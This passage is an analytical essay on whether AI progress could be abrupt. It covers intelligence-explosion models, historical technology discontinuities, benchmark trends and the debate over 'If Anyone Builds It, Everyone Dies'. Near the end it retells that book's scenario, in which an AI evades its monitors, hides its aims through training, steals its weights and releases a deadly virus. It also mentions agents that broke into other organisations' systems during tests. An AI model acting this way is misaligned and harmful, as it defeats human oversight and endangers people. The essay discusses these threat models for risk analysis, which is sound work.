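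That outcome is unlikely because, as Christiano argues, earlier, weaker systems would already have added much of the effort, spreading the thousandfold rise over years. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing to run than today's systems, and that the company uses all its computing to run AI researchers, leaving none for customers. But the formula itself doesn't rule out an abrupt change in research effort, so the case for continuity needs Christiano's argument about earlier systems.

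### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at what would happen if AI did all the research while the number of chips stayed the same. When software improves at a steady rate, r in their model is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collected measurements of software improvement and used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. OpenAI, for example, found that image-recognition software in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing that equally good software had needed in 2012. Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1. They write that the analysis "does NOT depend on any discontinuous jumps", only on ordinary improvements that feed back into themselves.

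Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

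The figure of 17 months is less certain than r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list among the factors that would slow an explosion. If r is the same but λ is 0.6, reaching ten times today's pace takes about 37 months. The time could also be shorter, because the calculation starts from today's pace, and Eth and Davidson expect progress to be much faster already by the time AI does all the research.

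The data also probably make r too high, because software and computing power grew together, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill counted research effort by the number of people who had published papers in an area, a rough measure that could make r too high or too low. Researchers have measured how efficiently companies train AI systems, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently those systems run.

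In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations, varying uncertain quantities such as r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten would. Even if progress is measured only once a year, only the second outcome comes near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the limits on interviews about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In an online discussion, one of them agreed with a critic that the range they used was too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

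### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Those estimates describe a world in which AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more staff or computing. The paper multiplies three quantities: how much better software gets when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI gets better, and how much AI improves when its software does. Acceleration can sustain itself if the product exceeds 1.

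They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They use 1 for the return to research, because software and the resources behind it have both roughly tripled each year. That is lower than all three central estimates in Chan and colleagues' paper. A regression on past AI systems gives about 6.5 for the third quantity, so the condition holds only if the missing one exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research that much more productive.

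AI's contribution to AI research at Anthropic probably didn't become a self-sustaining loop. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A self-sustaining loop would have needed productivity to rise about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overstated the gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

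Better chatbots did little for research in the early years, but recent gains have changed how researchers work, so the latest point is probably worth more than the average of 9 per cent. The condition is also local, so an acceleration could sustain itself for a while and then stop. METR's note on the paper says that none of the evidence for such an early end is overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

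The 2025 and 2026 studies overlap too much to count as independent confirmations of each other. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the September paper with 20 others, and Whitfill, whose estimates that paper uses, co-wrote the Cunningham paper. The studies all use variants of the same economic model and much of the same data.

Forecasts differ far more than the models do. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing would triple in pace by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 per cent. Effective computing counts better software as well as more chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. According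 to the update's title, the explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Experiments, chips and training time

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Automated researchers would compete with those experiments for chips. If a company had 20 million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

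How serious this is depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can test an idea on a small system and predict how it will work on a large one, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if experiments must grow with the training runs, because the same improvement makes those runs more efficient too, so the experiments have to grow to match.

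Much past progress in software may also have depended on computers getting bigger. Some methods greatly improve large systems but barely improve small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computing available for training sets a limit on how much better algorithms can help. On a fixed set of chips, even unlimited progress in algorithms could not then improve AI past that limit. They add that companies may have found methods suited to large systems because they were looking for them. If chips were scarce, human or automated researchers would have a reason to look for other methods.

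Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. On Chan and colleagues' path to ten times today's pace, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. No company could reach that rate by training each new system from scratch, as companies do now. It would have to keep improving an existing system or find much faster ways to train. If each round of improvement took some minimum time, software could still improve very fast, but it could not improve infinitely in a finite time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers the effect of such delays. The economist Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel research could also delay an explosion, even after AI has taken over the research.

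AI may also be good at improving only some parts of its own software. Suppose a training process has two steps that need equal amounts of computing, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no computing. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, then improves little further until someone speeds up the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. METR saw something similar when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains mostly stopped after they had used a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, while human effort kept producing gains for longer.

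An acceleration could also improve AI in only some fields. AI research suits automation because a program can try a change and quickly measure whether it worked. An AI might therefore become extraordinarily good at mathematics, coding and making AI more efficient, yet advance slowly in biology or chemistry, where it has to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think that this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would not produce the AI that nanotechnology scenarios require, but it could produce one that is very dangerous as a hacker.

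Some limits weaken over time, because companies earn more money from better AI and can spend it on more chips and data. This larger feedback loop could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. It is slower, since companies have to build factories and power stations, and it is much harder to hide.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI laboratories report that their use of AI in their own work has grown rapidly. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

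These numbers measure different things. The largest is the least informative, because writing code is only one part of research and a program can be long without being useful. The figure of 26 per cent is closer to the quantity used in the models. Even if AI did that quarter of the work instantly, research would be only about a third faster, by the formula for partial automation. The companies also produced these numbers themselves, and they have a commercial interest in their systems looking capable.

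Evidence about judgement is harder to dismiss. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with those of its AI systems. Systems from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026. Choosing what to try was expected to be one of the last things people would do better than AI. But the newest systems still fail at some jobs that experienced researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 couldn't solve certain debugging problems that take people hours or days.

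### A small lead that grows

Hanson's objection to the idea that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world still holds. Today's AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and buy similar chips. According to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues, systems that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best private ones.

An intelligence explosion would greatly widen the capability gap between a leading company and one four months behind. Software now becomes twice as good every 4.5 months, so the leader's is a little less than twice as good as its rival's. If both companies followed the same path ten times as fast and stayed four months apart, the leader's software would be more than 400 times better. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, that difference is about 40 points on the capabilities index, two and a half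 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The leader would then have a concentrated lead even though neither company had made a jump.

The lead would last only if the leader could keep its methods secret. Rivals might steal the software, hire someone who understood it, or learn enough from the finished product to copy it. A chip shortage or a government order might also slow the leader down. But secrecy would be easier than it was for earlier inventions, because a company can use a new AI in its own research for months before selling it. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the research without anyone outside knowing. They want governments to require reports on how much of the research AI does and how fast the AI is improving. Existing rules either don't cover these measures or leave them undefined.

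## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

The second premise of the objection is that technologies seldom break sharply from their trends and that AI shows no sign of doing so. Most of the evidence on past technologies comes from AI Impacts. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have put some measure far ahead of its trend, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a reward. For each candidate they picked measures with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day for the cotton gin. They compared each new record with what the earlier rate of progress would have produced by that date. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

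Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Many of these jumps appeared in data so sparse or noisy that a departure from the best-fitting curve meant little. In 12 trends, or 32 per cent, the researchers found a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced all of them:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
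| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
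| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | intercontinental missile | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | a new ceramic superconductor | warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not clearly jump ahead of their trends. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, because an earlier drug seems to have worked about as well, though it was much worse to take. After the printing press arrived, Western Europe's output of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, so the clearest effect was an acceleration. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs were about four years ahead of their trend in 2008. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers that neural networks could recognise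 images, was a few years ahead of a trend that was itself only two years old.

### Where the large jumps came from

In at least two cases, a technology improved steadily until it crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic this way. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for years without affecting the Atlantic record, and by the time one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

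The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace thinks someone who followed the speeds of both rockets and planes could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps depended more on what people wanted than on what they could build. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The German army accepted the Paris Gun's small shell and poor accuracy so that it could frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

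The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and which curve is used for the earlier trend. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The Royal Navy's ships grew along an accelerating curve, and measured against that curve instead of the usual exponential one, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

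Jumps of all sizes were most common in features that are desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. A feature that few people have worked on can improve suddenly when someone finally tries to improve it.

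Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, more fast progress is likely to follow a jump.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump on the list. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years of chemical explosives, beginning with gunpowder, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about once every 500 years. For the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, it was about 4,500, even with the casing and machinery included in the weight. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the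 old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts got about 7,000 years, and every other way it tried of drawing the trend gave more than 3,000.

The pace of progress also changed. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best weapons were about five million times as powerful as TNT by 1960. That is ten further doublings in 15 years.

The atomic bomb was not a leap in explosive power per dollar. One bomb cost about $335 million to make in 2014 dollars and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to $16,750 a ton. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs finished by 1946 raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it fits the idea that progress is smoother on the measures people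 care about most.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano accepts that the case for a jump is stronger for the bomb than for any other technology. Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge, so engineers had nothing to build in between. They also couldn't make a bomb cheaply by making it weak. Christiano's general argument against jumps assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology is much easier to build, and for these reasons that wasn't true of the bomb.

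The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether intelligence has a gap of this kind, and the history of explosives can't settle the question. It also doesn't support Yudkowsky's comparison with the first reactor. Grace points out that his comparison is about the start of a chain reaction, whereas explosive power leapt because of the amount of energy stored in an atomic nucleus.

Even this jump took years to become a military advantage. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive and a two-year lead would not. The United States led for slightly more than four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. His readers disputed whether that was enough, pointing out that the country had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948 and that new jet fighters could shoot down its slow bombers. Purifying uranium and plutonium took enormous factories. One reader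 argued that AI would be different because finished software can be copied at once. That is partly true, but the copies need computer chips to run on, which are also made in factories.

### A base rate for AI

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it calls 32 per cent something like an upper bound on the rate for technology in general. But it warns that it followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps elsewhere.

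Trends in the study had an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives a trend about a 5 per cent chance of one in 50 years. But these jumps were big enough to account for 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. The 14 per cent is more relevant to a danger that begins at some level of ability, because it is roughly the chance that a technology reaches a given level in a jump rather than by small steps. Both numbers are probably too high for technology as a whole, because the trends were hand-picked.

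Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, read up on each and judged whether it had a discontinuity. He found 19 that did, 12 of them big, and another 13 that might have. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. That gave him four in 50, which he rounded up to a 10 per cent chance that a technology has a large, clear jump at some time. From this he estimated a chance of about 1 per cent a year.

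For AI he raised these figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, looked to him like a possible jump. He admitted that he wasn't doing this "in a principled way". The chance of a large jump in AI within ten years is about 5 per cent on his adjusted figures and about 1 per cent on the unadjusted ones.

Sempere's method replaces one bias with another. He had to rely on quick personal judgements, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Eight of his technologies were also among AI Impacts' cases. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. An AI Impacts researcher added that a broad field contains many narrower technologies, any of which might jump. AI is such a field, and most of its possible jumps, such as a leap in diagnosing cancer, would be harmless,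 though a leap in predicting world politics might be worrying.

A low base rate could still be the wrong guide if AI is unlike other technologies. In its earlier review, AI Impacts considered several reasons to think so. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so whoever found it would make enormous progress in one step. The group replied that people have discovered many simple things without causing jumps. Another is that developers can make millions of copies of an AI. But this is true of all software, and a new audio player spreads without a jump because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. A third argument is that an AI needs many skills to replace a person, so by the time its weakest skill is good enough, others will be far better than human. The group answered that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are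 rare.

These replies show that the arguments are incomplete, but they don't show that their conclusion is false. They also depend on AI arriving in a world already full of slightly worse AI, which people who expect a jump deny. AI's actual record of progress is a better test.

### "Emergent" abilities

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest earlier language model, released only a few months before, had 17 billion. But GPT-3's error in predicting text fell about as much as its makers' scaling formula implied, so one researcher in the discussion of Sempere's post called GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress. Another answered that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still leap ahead in reasoning or writing code.

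In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tests such as three-digit addition, models of many sizes scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way of scoring produced most of these leaps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. Suppose that an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others:

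chance of a perfect answer = p^5

Suppose a test gives credit only when all five parts of an answer are right. If a model's chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, rises from 50 to 70 per cent, its expected score rises from 3 to 17 per cent. At 90 per cent, the score reaches 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly rather than in leaps. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing.

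Later work supported parts of both views. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value. This was true even when the scoring gave partial credit, so scoring can't explain every case in which an ability appears late. But it may be possible to predict when such abilities will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they used the results to forecast when models trained with up to four times as much computing would acquire it.

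### What the current measurements show

Any single test soon becomes too easy for new AI systems, so researchers have looked for longer-lasting measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on nearly 40 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch more recently estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5 after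 13 months, so progress has stayed close to the faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test, which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, much like the jumps and accelerations in the historical cases.

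The jump was tiny by historical standards, though. The largest step since reasoning models appeared took the record from 136.6, for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, to 142.7, for o1 in December. At 15 points a year, a gain of six points would take about five months. It took three, so the record moved less than two months ahead of its trend. Measured against the earlier rate of 8 points a year, it moved about six months ahead.

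Other details of the acceleration are less certain. The three measures that showed it mostly test programming and mathematics, where companies can train their models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It is also unclear whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that on METR's measure of AI progress, the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change on that measure in October. The methods may not be able to settle a difference of this size. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its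 technique looks for a single moment of change, although a real acceleration may be gradual.

METR measures an AI's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Globaia reports that this horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

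The newest horizons are very imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. When METR enlarged the collection in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4. METR also skips some models, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and in early October the last logged update to its page was five months old.

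An apparent leap can also depend on the success rate that the measure requires. GPT-5.2 had a 50 per cent horizon of 5.9 hours in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 doubled that record in about two months, when the trend would have taken more than four. But at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70.

METR's most recent evidence is of another acceleration, at a single company. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

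None of these records contains a jump of ten years, AI Impacts' threshold, but this is almost no evidence that AI progress is smooth, because AI is improving so quickly that such a jump would have to be enormous. With a doubling time of 131 days, ten years of progress is 28 doublings. To jump that far from 12 hours, an AI would have to complete tasks that take a person more than 300,000 years. On Epoch's index, it would have to gain 150 points at once, more than seven times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In 2020, a commenter on Sempere's post calculated that if a secret project had spent $1 trillion on an AI when the largest known projects were spending $100 million, it would have been slightly under four years ahead, because the computing used for AI was growing so quickly.

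For AI, a jump of even one year would be alarming, because it would put the best system 15 points above its predecessor on the index. No comparable jump has happened since the index began to accelerate, which is much better evidence for the critics than the absence of ten-year jumps.

### How a steady index fits with leaping scores

Results on two recent tests show why people might doubt that AI progress is steady. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent when the test was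 released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 per cent in September.

Part of the explanation is how the tests work. FrontierMath's problems changed between the two scores, after Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of them and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 63 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory, so the 37-point difference came from the software rather than from a better model.

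The main reason is mathematical. To build its index of mathematical ability, Epoch assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose that every question in a test has a difficulty of 160 and an a of 0.5, and that ability rises by a steady 15 points a year:

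| Month | Ability | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 155 | 8% |
| 8 | 160 | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 92% |
| 16 | 170 | 99% |

Ability rises by 5 points in every four-month period, but the score rises by 7 points in the first period and by 42 in each of the next two. The score then almost stops rising because it is near its maximum. It would rise more gradually on a test whose questions varied more in difficulty.

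The scores on ARC-AGI-3 roughly fit this pattern. A score of 0.5 per cent means odds of about 1 to 200. The odds improved about 86-fold in the four months to July, or threefold a month, and almost fourfold more in the six weeks to September, which is nearly the same pace. Three scores from three different models are too few to establish a trend, but they can be explained without a sudden jump in ability.

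Researchers also design new tests around what current AI can't do, so scores start close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. News reports then cover the steep rise. Scores on older tests, where AI already gets 95 per cent, hardly change, and few people write about them.

The index also measures ability only indirectly. Its scale depends on the statistical model behind it, much as an IQ scale does, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large as one from 130 to 140 in any sense that matters outside the tests. A steady rise in the index means that AI is improving steadily on the questions people have chosen to ask.

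### What a smooth trend can hide

An AI's abilities could pass a threshold as smoothly as the range of planes did in 1919. A chart of those abilities would show nothing unusual on the day the AI became able to escape from its operators or defeat a country's computer defences.

All-or-nothing scoring makes progress on tests look more abrupt than it is, but it may be the right way to judge some dangers. When an attack allows no second chances, a small gain in reliability can make the difference between failure and disaster. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a single mistake gives it away. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would succeed in 8 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would succeed in 61 per cent. An AI that could notice and repair its mistakes would do better in both cases, and its success rate would climb less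 suddenly.

A combined index can also hide a leap in one field, since a large gain on one or two of nearly 40 tests would barely move it. And AI Impacts' explanation for smooth progress, that people search hard for improvements in what they care about, applies only to abilities that companies are trying to improve. Companies work hard on programming, but presumably few are trying to make an AI that is good at deceiving its operators, so that ability could jump, as the size of ships did, rather than improve smoothly, as the price of explosives did. It may also improve along with general ability, and just as smoothly. Existing measurements don't show which is true.

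One of Sempere's readers thought these problems made the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk. He argued that with enough hindsight, somebody can find a smooth curve behind anything, including a pandemic. He preferred to ask whether a change is abrupt for the people who have to respond to it. For the Aztecs, he said, the Europeans' arrival was abrupt even though European shipbuilding had improved steadily for centuries.

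This goes too far, because a smooth trend is useful to anyone who is watching it and knows where the threshold is. In Grace's missile example, the necessary speed could be worked out from simple physics. With AI, people can watch the trend, but nobody knows at what score on Epoch's index a system would become uncontrollable. The reader's point is therefore strongest for AI, which is the case the objection is about. The historical record and the measurements of AI both support the claim that large jumps in level are unusual, but they give much less support to the claim that nothing abrupt will happen.

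Gradual progress makes it more likely that weaker systems will cause smaller accidents first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents may be early warnings.

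## The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Early warnings help only if people learn enough from them before an AI becomes too strong to stop. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people won't learn enough in time. Their thesis, quoted in Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. They therefore want an international ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. They say their argument doesn't need a discontinuity, but several reviewers disagree.

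The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in physics rules out superintelligence, and companies with strong incentives are trying to build it, so somebody eventually will.
2. Companies grow AI systems rather than designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed gives it something like wants of its own, which match its makers' intentions only loosely. Evolution favoured people who had children, for example, and people invented contraception.
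4. Whatever a superintelligence wants, it will have little use for people, and it will win any conflict with them.
5. People get only one chance to give it the right goals, and they will fail.

The claims about physics, training and conflict include no prediction of how fast AI will advance. Reviewers who suspected a hidden discontinuity mostly found it in the claim that people get only one chance.

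### The story of Sable

Chapters seven to nine tell a story about how the catastrophe could happen. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that uses a new technique to get smarter the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on all its chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable starts to think in a way that the monitoring software can't interpret, and it decides to escape. It shapes its work so that later training passes this aim on to the version that Galvanic sells. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run the model where nobody is watching.

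Sable then steals cryptocurrency, recruits human helpers, sabotages rival companies and gains access to biological laboratories. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives people an average of a dozen kinds of cancer. Governments give it more and more computing power to search for cures, and companies use AI to replace the workers they have lost. Sable doesn't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the power on. It also puts off improving itself, because a smarter successor might not share its goals. It becomes a true superintelligence only once it is in control.

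The story thus avoids two weaknesses of the older scenarios. Sable waits until it can do without the human economy, and it wins before any intelligence explosion or nanotechnology. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, says in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### Collier's objection

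Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She thinks two of the book's main conclusions depend on fast takeoff: that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and that present safety research can't prevent this. She argues that if AI advances continuously, even fairly fast, researchers can learn from each system about the next, and "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

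In response to an earlier version of Collier's review, Yudkowsky said he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier reports his answer and rejects it.

Harms defended Yudkowsky at greater length. He thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but that slower progress would probably end in catastrophe too. He also warns that continuous progress isn't necessarily slow, since the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolates existing trends and still arrives at an explosion. To explain why there is only one chance, he compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered late. Engineers already have relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid because failure would kill everyone.

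The comparison answers part of Collier's objection, because it shows that people with relevant experience can still have only one chance. But it also shows that a first attempt may succeed, as it did in 2022 when NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small, harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an asteroid doesn't try to avoid being hit. Their book also compares the problem to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for any flaw in the defences.

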